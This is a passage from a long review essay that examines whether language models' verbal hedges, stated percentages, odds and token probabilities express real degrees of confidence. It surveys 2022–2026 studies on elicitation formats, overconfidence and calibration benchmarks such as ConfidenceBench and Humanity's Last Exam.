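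Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested probability words alone, without statements. They gave eleven expressions to 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and asked each model ten times for a number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", where the models averaged about 51 and people about 37. People disagree about what this word means, so it is hard to call either number a mistake.

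For the other words, the models' numbers were mostly somewhat higher than people's. If "likely" and "unlikely" were equally far from 50%, their numbers would add up to 100%. People's add up to 85% and the models' to about 96%. A reader who takes a model's "unlikely" in the usual human sense will therefore put the probability a few points too low.

In their abstract, Petridis and colleagues describe a systematic upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but their results show an upward bias for positive words too. The extra inflation of negative words averaged only about 2 points, with a median of 0.9, which is very little compared with the spread among Wark's analysts. When the models also had to explain their answers, the extra inflation could not be distinguished from noise. Petridis and colleagues call it "suggestive rather than established".

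Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model matched words and numbers consistently. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that fits it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stands for. A model that turned 80 into "likely" and "likely" into 72 would have an error of 8. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25. The average error was 4.5 for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some error is unavoidable, because a model with only a handful of phrases must use each for several numbers. Four small models did worse than a constant answer of 50, and one of them, Mistral-7B, gave answers indistinguishable from chance. In a comparable test in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), the numbers people gave for 18 expressions agreed closely with the expressions they accepted for given numbers.

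### Choosing a phrase for a known probability

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models something closer to a real task than translating isolated words. Each prompt contained 100 simulated probabilities from a forecasting system, in a setting such as flood or cancer prediction. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast itself was.

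The models generally picked the same phrase when given the same input, but their choices did not follow the size of the numbers well, especially for the certainty of the forecast. A model scored lower if it called a smaller probability "likely" and a larger one "unlikely". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then put the two key figures in the prompt, so the models did not have to work them out from the samples. The setting then mattered less, but the phrases still matched the numbers poorly, so they attribute the problem to the step of turning numbers into phrases.

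This result may not conflict much with the vocabulary test, though it looks worse. Six of the nine models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and small models also did badly at translating words back and forth. The scoring is debatable too, because a model lost marks for leaving phrases unused. On the IPCC's scale, "virtually certain" means 99% or more, but the highest probability in the experiment was 95%, so a model that followed the scale exactly would never have used the phrase and could have lost marks.

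### A model's own "fairly sure"

In these experiments, the probability came from outside the model. To report its own confidence, a model has to choose words that fit it, and it might fail to do so even with a perfect command of the vocabulary.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numerical values people give to 115 hedges and compared them with values fitted to GPT-4o's record of right and wrong answers. On a set of science questions, "very likely" had a human value of 0.853 and a fitted value of 0.355. GPT-4o could be using the phrase for doubtful answers, or it could mean what people mean by it and be overconfident. The fitted values also look unstable. The fitted value for "likely" is exactly zero, which would mean that every answer with that word was wrong, and the fit used only 300 questions from each dataset, so there was little data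 for rare hedges.

What we want to know is whether a hedge goes with a steady level of confidence inside the model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, try to measure this directly. They take a sentence the model has written, sample further answers to the same question, and count how many contradict it. The confidence of the sentence is the share that do not, which is a form of answer consistency. The *marker internal confidence* of a hedge $E$ is the average over the $S$ sentences in which the model uses it:

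$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \text{ containing } E} \text{conf}(s)$$

If a model writes "I think" in four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the value for "I think" is their average, 0.75. The model doesn't have to use the phrase as people do. A model that reliably wrote "perhaps" when its confidence was near 0.9 would pass.

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They used some questions to assign each hedge a confidence value, then measured how far the confidence of new sentences containing that hedge differed from that value. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on other sets. All the models did worse on other sets, though the difference was small for some, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

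A model can achieve an error of 0.11 without using its hedges to mark different levels of confidence. If its confidence is around 0.9 for nearly all its sentences, any hedge will predict that confidence fairly well. The hedges' values were in fact close together, with a standard deviation between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. With a mean of 0.8, 8% is a standard deviation of only about 0.06, which leaves little room for a difference between "I think" and "almost certainly".

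Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the expressions, which made the order of the hedges look more stable. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, the rankings from different sets of questions had an average correlation of 0.88 with "no hedge" included and 0.27 without it. Most of the other models they report in detail showed a similar though smaller drop. Whether the model hedges at all therefore seems to be the dependable signal, and a reader can't learn much from its choice of "probably" over "possibly".

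There are two reasons not to judge the models too harshly. First, what avalanche forecasters meant by "likely" also varied with what they were describing, and we have no comparable measurement for people, since nobody can ask a person the same question many times without them remembering the earlier times. Second, answer consistency is an imperfect standard, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If a model's hedges tracked its reliability better than consistency does, they would look erratic by this standard. Still, that would not easily explain why the hedges bunch together. When Liu and Cohan told four of the models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, the values bunched even more.

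David Lewis's account of convention requires speakers to be truthful and listeners to trust them. Large recent models have learned to do most of what a listener must, since they can estimate roughly what probability people attach to each word. There is much weaker evidence that they choose words to fit their own confidence, as a truthful speaker would.

### Odds

Odds should leave less room for misunderstanding than "likely", because they translate exactly into probabilities. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked three models from 2024 for fair betting odds that their answers to 187 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect were correct. They followed de Finetti's method, telling each model that a person could either bet a dollar at its odds or force it to bet a dollar against them. In a separate test, the models gave a confidence score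 from 0 to 100.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of 1:1 | 55% of questions | 22% | 2% |
| Other odds | some above 1, some below | all below 1 | above 1, with two exceptions |
| Confidence score of 95 or more | 40% of questions | 78% | 86% |
| Right answers | 67% | 71% | 68% |

A model that is right about two times in three should offer odds of around 2:1 in favour of its answer. Odds of 1:1 on a yes-or-no question imply a 50% chance, the same as a guess. When Pawitan and Holmes replaced the long prompt with a short request for fair odds, GPT-4o gave 1:1 on 81% of the questions. It had scored its confidence at 95 or more on 40% of all the questions, so at least a fifth must have received both a score that high and odds of 1:1.

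GPT-4 Turbo's odds are even stranger if taken literally, because they imply that it rated most of its own answers as more likely wrong than right. But the prompt asked what odds the model "would offer", as one might ask a bookmaker, and bookmakers give favourites low odds. GPT-4 Turbo may have quoted odds in that way, while Mistral gave the odds in favour. If so, both models followed conventions that people use, but a reader couldn't tell which convention each model was using.

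To compare the models, Pawitan and Holmes inverted all odds below 1, so that 1 to 4 became 4 to 1. They then found no significant link between the odds and either accuracy or the confidence score in any model except GPT-4o. But in GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, the odds were significantly associated with whether the model kept its answer when asked in plain terms to think again.

Pawitan and Holmes conclude from all their tests that these models have no internally coherent sense of confidence, but the odds alone don't support so strong a conclusion. A person who has never placed a bet may give a silly answer about odds and still be much surer of some things than of others. If GPT-4o had no internal degrees of confidence, its confidence scores should have been as uninformative as its odds, but it got 80% of the questions right when its score was 95 or more and 60% when it was lower. Pawitan and Holmes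 suspect that it misunderstood betting odds, perhaps because they had told it to be brief. GPT-4 Turbo is a less clear case, since its accuracy was practically the same whether its score was high or low.

A better experiment would test separately whether a model understands odds and whether it uses them to express confidence. The researcher would first check that the model can convert "3 to 1 in favour" to 75% and back, then compare the percentage and the odds in favour that it gives for the same answer in separate conversations. If the model fails the conversion, it doesn't know the format, and its odds aren't evidence about its degrees of belief either way. If it converts correctly but keeps giving odds of 1:1 while its percentages rise and fall with the difficulty of the question, it knows what odds mean but isn't using them to report whatever the percentages reflect. The trouble with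 odds would begin to suggest that there is no degree of belief to report only if the model's percentages, its odds and its willingness to stand by its answers all failed to vary together.

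## How is a stated probability obtained, and how much does it depend on the asking?

A researcher who wants to measure a model's confidence has to decide whether to ask for it along with the question or afterwards, on what scale, and how many times. If the model's figures report a degree of belief, these choices shouldn't matter much. A colleague who is fairly sure the answer is Smetana stays fairly sure whether someone asks him for a percentage or a mark out of twenty.

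### Ways of asking

These are the main methods, each with a short prompt of the kind researchers use:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer and number together | "Who composed *The Bartered Bride*? Give your best guess and the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it is right." |
| Number in a separate turn | After the answer: "How likely is it that your answer is right? Reply with a number from 0 to 100." |
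| Labelled classes | "How confident are you in this answer: very low, low, medium, high or very high?" |
| Odds | "What odds in favour of your answer would be fair?" |
| Several candidates | "Name the three likeliest composers. Give each a probability, and give one to 'someone else', so that the total is 100%." |
| Reasoning first | "Set out the reasons for and against your answer, then give the probability that it is right." |
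| Repeated sampling | Any of these prompts in 100 fresh conversations. The researcher averages the figures. |
| Token probability | "Did Smetana compose *The Bartered Bride*? Answer Yes or No." The researcher reads the probability of "Yes" from the output layer. |

An early example is *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), in which OpenAI's GPT-3 worked out that 952 minus 55 is 897 and gave its confidence as "61%" in one format and "Medium" in another.

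When a model gives its answer and its number together, it writes the number as a continuation of its own answer. If the researcher asks for the number in a separate turn, she can first replace the answer with one the model never gave and see whether the number changes. She can also explain the scale. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines 100 as total certainty and 70 as moderate confidence. This helps establish a shared convention, though mentioning 70 may also make the model more likely to write it.

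Asking a model for several candidate answers makes it mention alternatives to its own answer. If the model reasons first, the number it gives also depends on that reasoning, so it may reflect different information. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) has models play customers and compares three methods: the probability of "YES" in a forced choice between "YES" and "NO", the same probability after a few sentences of reasoning, and a written number from 0 to 100.

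### Crowding at the top of the scale

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used at most 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 for 68% of the questions.

Rounding alone does little harm, since rounding to the nearest five changes a probability by at most 2.5 points. But Gemini gave a probability of 100% to many answers, about a fifth of which were wrong, and that number doesn't distinguish the safe answers from the doubtful ones.

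A coarser scale made models' confidence ratings a little more informative. Dai and Wang divided how well each model's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones by how well they could have done so, given the model's performance on the task. A ratio of 1 would mean that the ratings did as well as they could. Moving from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Oddly, Dai and Wang compute both parts of the ratio from the confidence ratings, so the direction of the change is probably more trustworthy than its size.

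Dai and Wang also changed the ends of the scale. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' ratings stayed near the top, which they take as a sign that the models did not adapt to the new range. This evidence is weak, because a model that is nearly certain should give a rating near the top of either scale. The models' continued preference for round numbers on ranges such as 0 to 73 is stronger evidence, because round numbers have no special meaning there.

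Small models can state high confidence in nearly every answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a confidence percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the figures were 95% or higher, and two of the models never gave a figure below 50%. Such figures are of little use for deciding which answers to check.

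Cacioli then tried ten labelled classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, compared with 59% to 76% when asked for a percentage. The labels may not be the cause, because the instruction told the models to rate "the answer above" without asking them to give an answer. Cacioli acknowledges that the failure may be specific to this prompt.

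A model that writes 95 for nearly everything could still have degrees of belief. In this experiment, the average percentage across the seven models tended to be lower for harder questions, with a correlation of 0.50. Cacioli concludes that the models contain information about difficulty, but that simply asking for a percentage doesn't bring out most of it.

### Whose answer is it?

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. They showed six open models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, either in the model's part of the conversation or in the user's. They then asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct.

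On average, the models stated a percentage 18 points higher when the answer appeared as their own. The difference was 27 points when they chose from labels between "very low" and "very high", which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues converted to numbers. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points with percentages and 22 with labels. Among the open models, the difference in percentages ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35 points for the larger Qwen model.

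A difference in this direction can be rational. If the colleague finds an old note in his own handwriting that names Smetana, he may reasonably think he had a good source when he wrote it. The model, however, has the same question and the same training in both versions. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since the prompts used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

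The experimenters tried all four options in this way, so the model often had to rate an answer it would not have chosen. Only one option can be right, so its confidence in the four should add up to no more than 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

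### Does the number depend on the answer?

In a simpler test, Kim and Kang put a supplied answer where the model would have written its guess, didn't say where the answer came from, and let the model write only the probability. When they supplied the model's own earlier answer, the stated probability moved by at most 2.2 points on average for any combination of model and question set. The procedure itself therefore has little effect on the stated probability.

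The spelling of the answer had a larger effect. In one set of trivia questions with several accepted forms of each answer, the standard form received a probability 11 points higher than the first listed alternative. Across all four question sets, a right answer received a probability only 6 points higher than a plausible wrong one. The wrong answer received the higher probability in 22% of these pairs of right and wrong answers, and the two probabilities were equal in 46%.

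The spelling effect is reasonable in some cases. A colleague who is sure that "Bedřich Smetana" composed the opera might hesitate over "Friedrich Smetana", the German form of the name, because he is unsure whether it is the same man. The small gap between right and wrong answers is harder to justify. The models did give absurd answers low probabilities, with the correct answer to some other question receiving only 18% on average. But their probabilities differed little between right answers and plausible wrong ones.

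Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, turn this into a general test. They check whether a confidence figure stays the same when a researcher rewords the prompt or paraphrases the answer, and whether it changes when the answer means something else. The usual accuracy measures can miss a failure on the last check. In a simulation, they gave each question a difficulty between 0 and 1, and let the chance of a right answer fall as the difficulty rose. An estimator that used only the question's difficulty and ignored the answer had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which would be an excellent result for a real model.

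They then tested ten ways of estimating confidence, one of which was to ask the model for it, on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models of up to 123 billion parameters. Most methods gave steady figures when the prompt or the wording of the answer changed, but most also did badly at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

For the programme writer, this would mean that "90%" describes the question. If the model would also have written "90%" after naming Dvořák, she has learned that the question looks easy, which is useful, but not how strongly the model believes that *Smetana* is right. A degree of belief is about a particular proposition, so it differs from the difficulty of a question even when the two are correlated.

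### Five estimates instead of one

Asking a model for several estimates might give a better figure than asking for one. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five estimates of the same probability, with a weight for each, and took the weighted average. In one example, Jhang described a keen birdwatcher to an OpenAI model and asked how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. The model gave 2% when asked for one figure. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a weighted average of 1.925%.

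The two methods do not always agree so well. Jhang tested four other models on two kinds of problem for which one can calculate the correct probability. The first kind required the model to combine a base rate with a piece of evidence. The second required it to combine the success rates of two groups, which the problem stated either as success rates or as failure rates. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

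| Request | Base rate and evidence | Success or failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |
| Arithmetic first, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |

So the five weighted estimates doubled the error on one task and removed most of it on the other. When Jhang gave the same five estimates equal weight, the error changed by less than 0.1 points. The request for weights must therefore have done the harm by changing the estimates the models wrote, rather than through the averaging.

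Jhang also found that 0–13 and 0–15 scales raised the error on base-rate problems by about 7 points compared with a 0–100 scale. This seems to conflict with Dai and Wang's preference for a 0–20 scale, but the tasks differ. A model that has calculated 64% can easily make a mistake when converting it to 8.32 on a 0–13 scale. In general, Jhang's results are better evidence of how models calculate than of how sure they are of an answer. They do show that changing the format can change the number a model arrives at, as well as how it writes that number.

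### Does chance defeat a report?

Keeling and Street object that the number a model states depends partly on chance. This objection applies to every format in which a model writes a number. In their sense, a stated number would directly indicate a credence only if the model had a credence of $c$ in a proposition exactly when it stated $c$.

This argument works against direct indication, but hardly any measurement meets that standard. A bathroom scale whose readings vary by half a kilo doesn't directly indicate weight either. Keeling and Street themselves make the comparison with people, whose credence may dispose them to give a number in roughly the right range without determining the exact figure.

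Suppose a researcher asks about Smetana in 100 fresh conversations, and the model writes 90% in 60 of them, 80% in 30 and 95% in 10. The average is

$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 95 = 87.5.$$

None of the conversations produced exactly 87.5%, but all came within 7.5 points of it. The standard deviation is about 5 points, so the average of 100 such runs would vary by only about half a point. If the programme writer should check the name whenever its probability is below 80%, none of the 100 replies would have given her a reason to check, so the figure is still useful to her despite the random variation.

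People's estimates vary in a similar way. Jhang cites studies in which averaging one person's repeated estimates improved accuracy, which suggests that each estimate contained some information and some noise. This variation is easier to study in a model, because it doesn't remember its earlier replies. Five estimates in one reply are a poor substitute for five separate replies, because the earlier estimates can influence the later ones.

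The spread of figures also depends on settings that have nothing to do with the model's beliefs, such as temperature and, as Keeling and Street point out, the sampling method. In top-$p$ sampling, the program chooses from only the most likely tokens, keeping just enough for their probabilities to add up to $p$. If the 100 replies reflect the model's true probabilities at a temperature of 1, setting $p$ to 0.8 would remove the 95% replies and lower the average to 86.7. Halving the temperature instead would raise it to 88.2. At a temperature of 0, where the program always takes the most likely token, every reply would be 90%. Keeling and Street recommend a temperature of 1 and removing no tokens, which is sensible, but in this example these choices change the average by about three points at most.

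An average of the model's replies can still mislead. If half the replies were 95% and half were 15%, the average would be 55%, even though no reply was close to that figure. The researcher would do better to investigate what differs between the two groups of replies than to report 55% as the model's credence.

Chance is also a poor explanation for the results earlier in this section. Kim and Kang, Cacioli, and Dai and Wang all had the model choose the most likely token every time, so there was no random sampling. The stated probabilities still clustered at the top of the scale and changed with the spelling of an answer. Averaging over 100 conversations would not remove an effect that is present in all of them.

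Always taking the model's likeliest token can hide information. Suppose a model is asked for its confidence in two answers. For one about a famous opera, it gives "95" a probability of 0.9 and "90" a probability of 0.1. For one about an obscure opera, it gives "95" a probability of 0.4, "90" 0.35 and "80" 0.25. A program that takes the likeliest token will write 95% both times, but the averages over many random draws would be about 94.5% and 89.5%. Averaging like this might remove some of the crowding that Cacioli found, though we can't tell from his experiment how much.

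Keeling and Street have a better objection, which applies even when the settings are well chosen. They argue that nobody has given a reason to think that the model's credence, if it has one, shapes the distribution of figures. The 100 replies might centre on 87.5% because the model is about that sure, or because people who have just named a composer tend to give a similar figure. More samples would locate the centre more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

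### Reading a credence from "Yes"

If the random draw is the problem, a researcher could skip it and read the model's token probabilities. She then needs a rule for matching token probabilities to credences. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle, and they consider three.

Suppose someone asks a model "Did Smetana compose *The Bartered Bride*?" and the next piece of text has these probabilities, which are invented:

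| Next piece of text | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "yes", "sure", "absolutely" | 0.15 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.15 |
| "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" | 0.12 |
| Words that do not answer the question | 0.08 |

The *simple* principle takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, which gives 0.50. But "sure" affirms the proposition just as well, so if the model wrote "sure" instead of "Yes" more often, the measured credence would fall even though the model was no less confident about Smetana.

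The *additive* principle therefore sums the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens, which gives 0.65. The same method gives a credence of 0.15 that Smetana did not compose the opera, so the two add up to only 0.80. Some of the missing probability belongs to words like Keeling and Street's examples, "triangle" and "Basingstoke". The principle would thus treat a model's tendency to produce irrelevant words as a lack of confidence in both answers.

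The *normalised* principle leaves such words out by dividing the affirmative probability by the total for affirmative and negative tokens:

$$\frac{0.65}{0.65 + 0.15} \approx 0.81$$

The principle also leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely", which do express an attitude to the proposition, and this can produce absurd results. If a model gives "unlikely" a probability of 0.95, "Yes" 0.04 and "No" 0.01, the principle assigns it a credence of 0.80 that Smetana composed the opera.

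A more complicated principle could include these words, but it would have to combine each word's probability with the strength of the attitude it expresses. It would also have to favour one wording of the question over others with the same meaning.

Researchers try to keep models from answering with awkward words such as "probably". *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* instructs the model to answer exactly "YES" or "NO" and then applies a version of the normalised principle to those two words. This deals with the awkward words, but the probabilities still depend on the instruction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured the probability that a model would call an answer true, and found that it was 16 points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own.

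The instruction also affects how well the probability of the answer's tokens separates right answers from wrong ones. In Kim and Kang's experiment with fixed answers, the token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.70 for the stated probabilities. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the context clearly reversed which measure did better, so a researcher could have reached either conclusion by choosing the prompt.

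Even if the wording made no difference, a token probability, which is a model's tendency to write something, need not equal the strength of any belief behind it. For comparison, a person who is 0.8 sure that Smetana composed the opera, and who must answer yes or no, will normally say yes every time, not just four times in five. Her probability of saying yes is therefore close to 1, although her credence is 0.8.

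Token probabilities can still be evidence of a model's credence. A model that strongly tends to answer "Yes" may well be surer than one that gives "Yes" and "No" similar probabilities. The three principles fail because they equate credence with a suitably adjusted token probability.

### Which variation matters

Random variation around a stable centre is harmless. It makes a single reply less precise, as it does with people, but a researcher can reduce it by asking again. Rounding is also harmless, unless nearly every answer gets the same figure. A model that always writes 95% may well have degrees of belief, but readers can't learn them from that figure.

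A constant shift would be more serious for the programme writer than for a researcher. If a model's stated probability were always exactly 18 points higher when it rated its own answer, a researcher could subtract 18 to recover the figure it would otherwise have given. Both figures would depend on the same state, and only the convention for reporting it would differ.

However, the shift that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found does not seem to be constant. Some wrong answers that received almost no confidence when they came from the user received up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. If a change of format moves some answers by 60 points and others hardly at all, it can change their order, so that the model states more confidence in A than in B in one format but less in the other. In that case, no conversion between the scales can reconcile the two, and something besides the model's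 confidence in the answer must be affecting the results in at least one format.

Confidence ratings obtained in different ways may still have something in common. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found a moderate correlation between ratings given with the answer and ratings given separately, which is too high for the two to be unrelated. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared four wordings of the confidence question in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. For each of the three alternative wordings, three or four of the five internal components that mattered most were the same as for the original. So rewording the question probably doesn't make the model produce its figure in an entirely new way.

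A stated figure probably mixes several influences, such as how hard the question looks, whether the model has already committed to the answer, how familiar the answer's wording is, and which round numbers the model tends to write. A degree of belief in the answer may be another, but its influence seems to vary with the format and the model. The programme writer can make a rough check by asking, in a new conversation, how likely it is that Dvořák composed *The Bartered Bride*. If the model writes "90%" again, its first figure was very weak evidence that Smetana composed it.

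## How well do stated probabilities match how often models are right?

When researchers ask for confidence in the same way each time, they can compare a model's stated probabilities with how often it is right. How closely the two match varies a good deal from model to model, and even more from one set of questions to another.

### Early results

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had language models answer questions, then asked each model whether its answer was true. They took the probability the model assigned to "True" as its confidence. They summed up the result in their title, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

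Some studies then suggested that training chat models on human preferences had worsened the calibration of their token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) instead asked five chat models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, to state a probability. They compared this with the share of ten samples that gave the model's most common answer. (They call this share the model's conditional probability; the first section called it answer consistency.) The stated probability was usually better calibrated. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 for stated probabilities and 0.078 for consistency.

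GPT-4 did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, with errors of 0.35 and 0.45. Asking it for four guesses, each with a probability, reduced the 0.35 error to about 0.20.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Miao Xiong and colleagues, also in 2023, found that models' stated confidence was often too high, though it tended to improve as models became more capable. *Confidence Bench*'s own test shows how far the improvement had gone by early 2026.

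### Two hundred private questions

ConfidenceBench consists of 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Matthew ffrench-Constant wrote them all without help from a model and keeps them private, so models cannot have memorised them. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds:

- physical situations, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
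- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a wrong option
- single words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of *Harry Potter*
- facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

The prompt asks for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. It explains that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Fifteen models answered every question three times at a temperature of 1. The main measure is the Brier score. Someone who guesses every answer and always writes 25% can expect a score of

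$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875,$$

and five of the fifteen models did worse than that.

Accuracy affects the Brier score too, which makes the scores hard to compare. A model that is right in a share $a$ of cases, and writes exactly $a$ every time, is perfectly calibrated and scores $a(1-a)$. The last column of this table gives that figure for comparison:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always stating its accuracy |
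|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, which they say is Claude Opus 4.6. Their evidence for this ranking is thin, since the two Brier scores agree to three decimal places and both models' scores varied more than that between runs. The last column makes a better case. Gemini would have scored 0.143 without telling any of its answers apart, and its actual figures improved on that by 0.040. Claude Opus 4.6 made more mistakes, but its figures improved on the constant one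 by 0.079. Claude Opus 4.5 was right nearly as often as its successor and had twice its calibration error.

The volunteer's figures improved on the constant figure by 0.103, the largest improvement. But this was one person with internet access and a minute for each question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were nearly all close to 25% or above 80%, but its accuracy hardly rose with its stated confidence. It would have done much better by stating 55% every time. It was one of the newest models in the test, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

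Mixing four kinds of question makes the good scores a little less impressive. The question about the kiosk is obviously unanswerable, so a model can write "25%" for it without any access to what it does or doesn't know. The better models did write about 25% for such questions, but they were right more often than that. Perhaps the options gave something away, or perhaps the models just used the figure the prompt offered for guessing.

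The 50 questions about single words all look alike, so a model can give high figures to its right answers and low figures to its wrong ones only if something distinguishes the pages it remembers from those it doesn't. Good discrimination among these questions would therefore be better evidence that its figures report its degrees of belief than good discrimination among all 200.

### Humanity's Last Exam

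Calibration looks much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), who present the test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, prompt each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and another model marks the answer against the known one. To calculate the calibration error, they group the answers, square the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, average the squares and take the square root. This root-mean-square error gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does.

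The first three rows below come from that paper, and the other three from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which took them from Scale AI's leaderboard in May 2026. The last column gives the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it always wrote "100%".

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error from always writing 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
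| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

By late November 2026, the most accurate entry on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard got 54.8% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 39. The second most accurate entry got 46.5% right, and its calibration error of 20 was the lowest on the leaderboard.

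Calibration errors have fallen from nearly 90 to between 20 and about 50, partly because models now get more questions right. Even a model that always writes "100%" becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was barely better calibrated than such a model, which is consistent with Dai and Wang's finding that its ratings cluster at 100. The entry with an error of 20 has nearly the same accuracy as Gemini, so a model can be this accurate without being as overconfident.

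There are two reasons to think that these errors exaggerate how overconfident models are. One is that contributors could only submit questions that the leading models of the time had failed. Suppose a model states 90% for 1,000 answers and gets 900 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A researcher who keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong will find it overconfident by 90 points. Something like this must have happened to the models used to filter the questions. Later models weren't used in the filtering, but they probably make some of the same mistakes.

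This only partly excuses the models' overconfidence. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A person who had never studied hummingbirds would realize at once that her answer was likely to be wrong.

The other reason is that many of the official answers are wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check all 2,500 questions. They could confirm only 668 as they stood, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. When the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong, which makes it look overconfident. With the corrections, the calibration errors of the seven models they report fell by 7 to 10 points, for example from 45 to 36 for GPT-5.2 and from 40 to 32 for Claude Opus 4.6, so most of the error remained. Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and repair the faulty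 questions, so the corrected answers may lean towards the ones that models give, and some of this improvement may not be real.

### Problems nobody had solved

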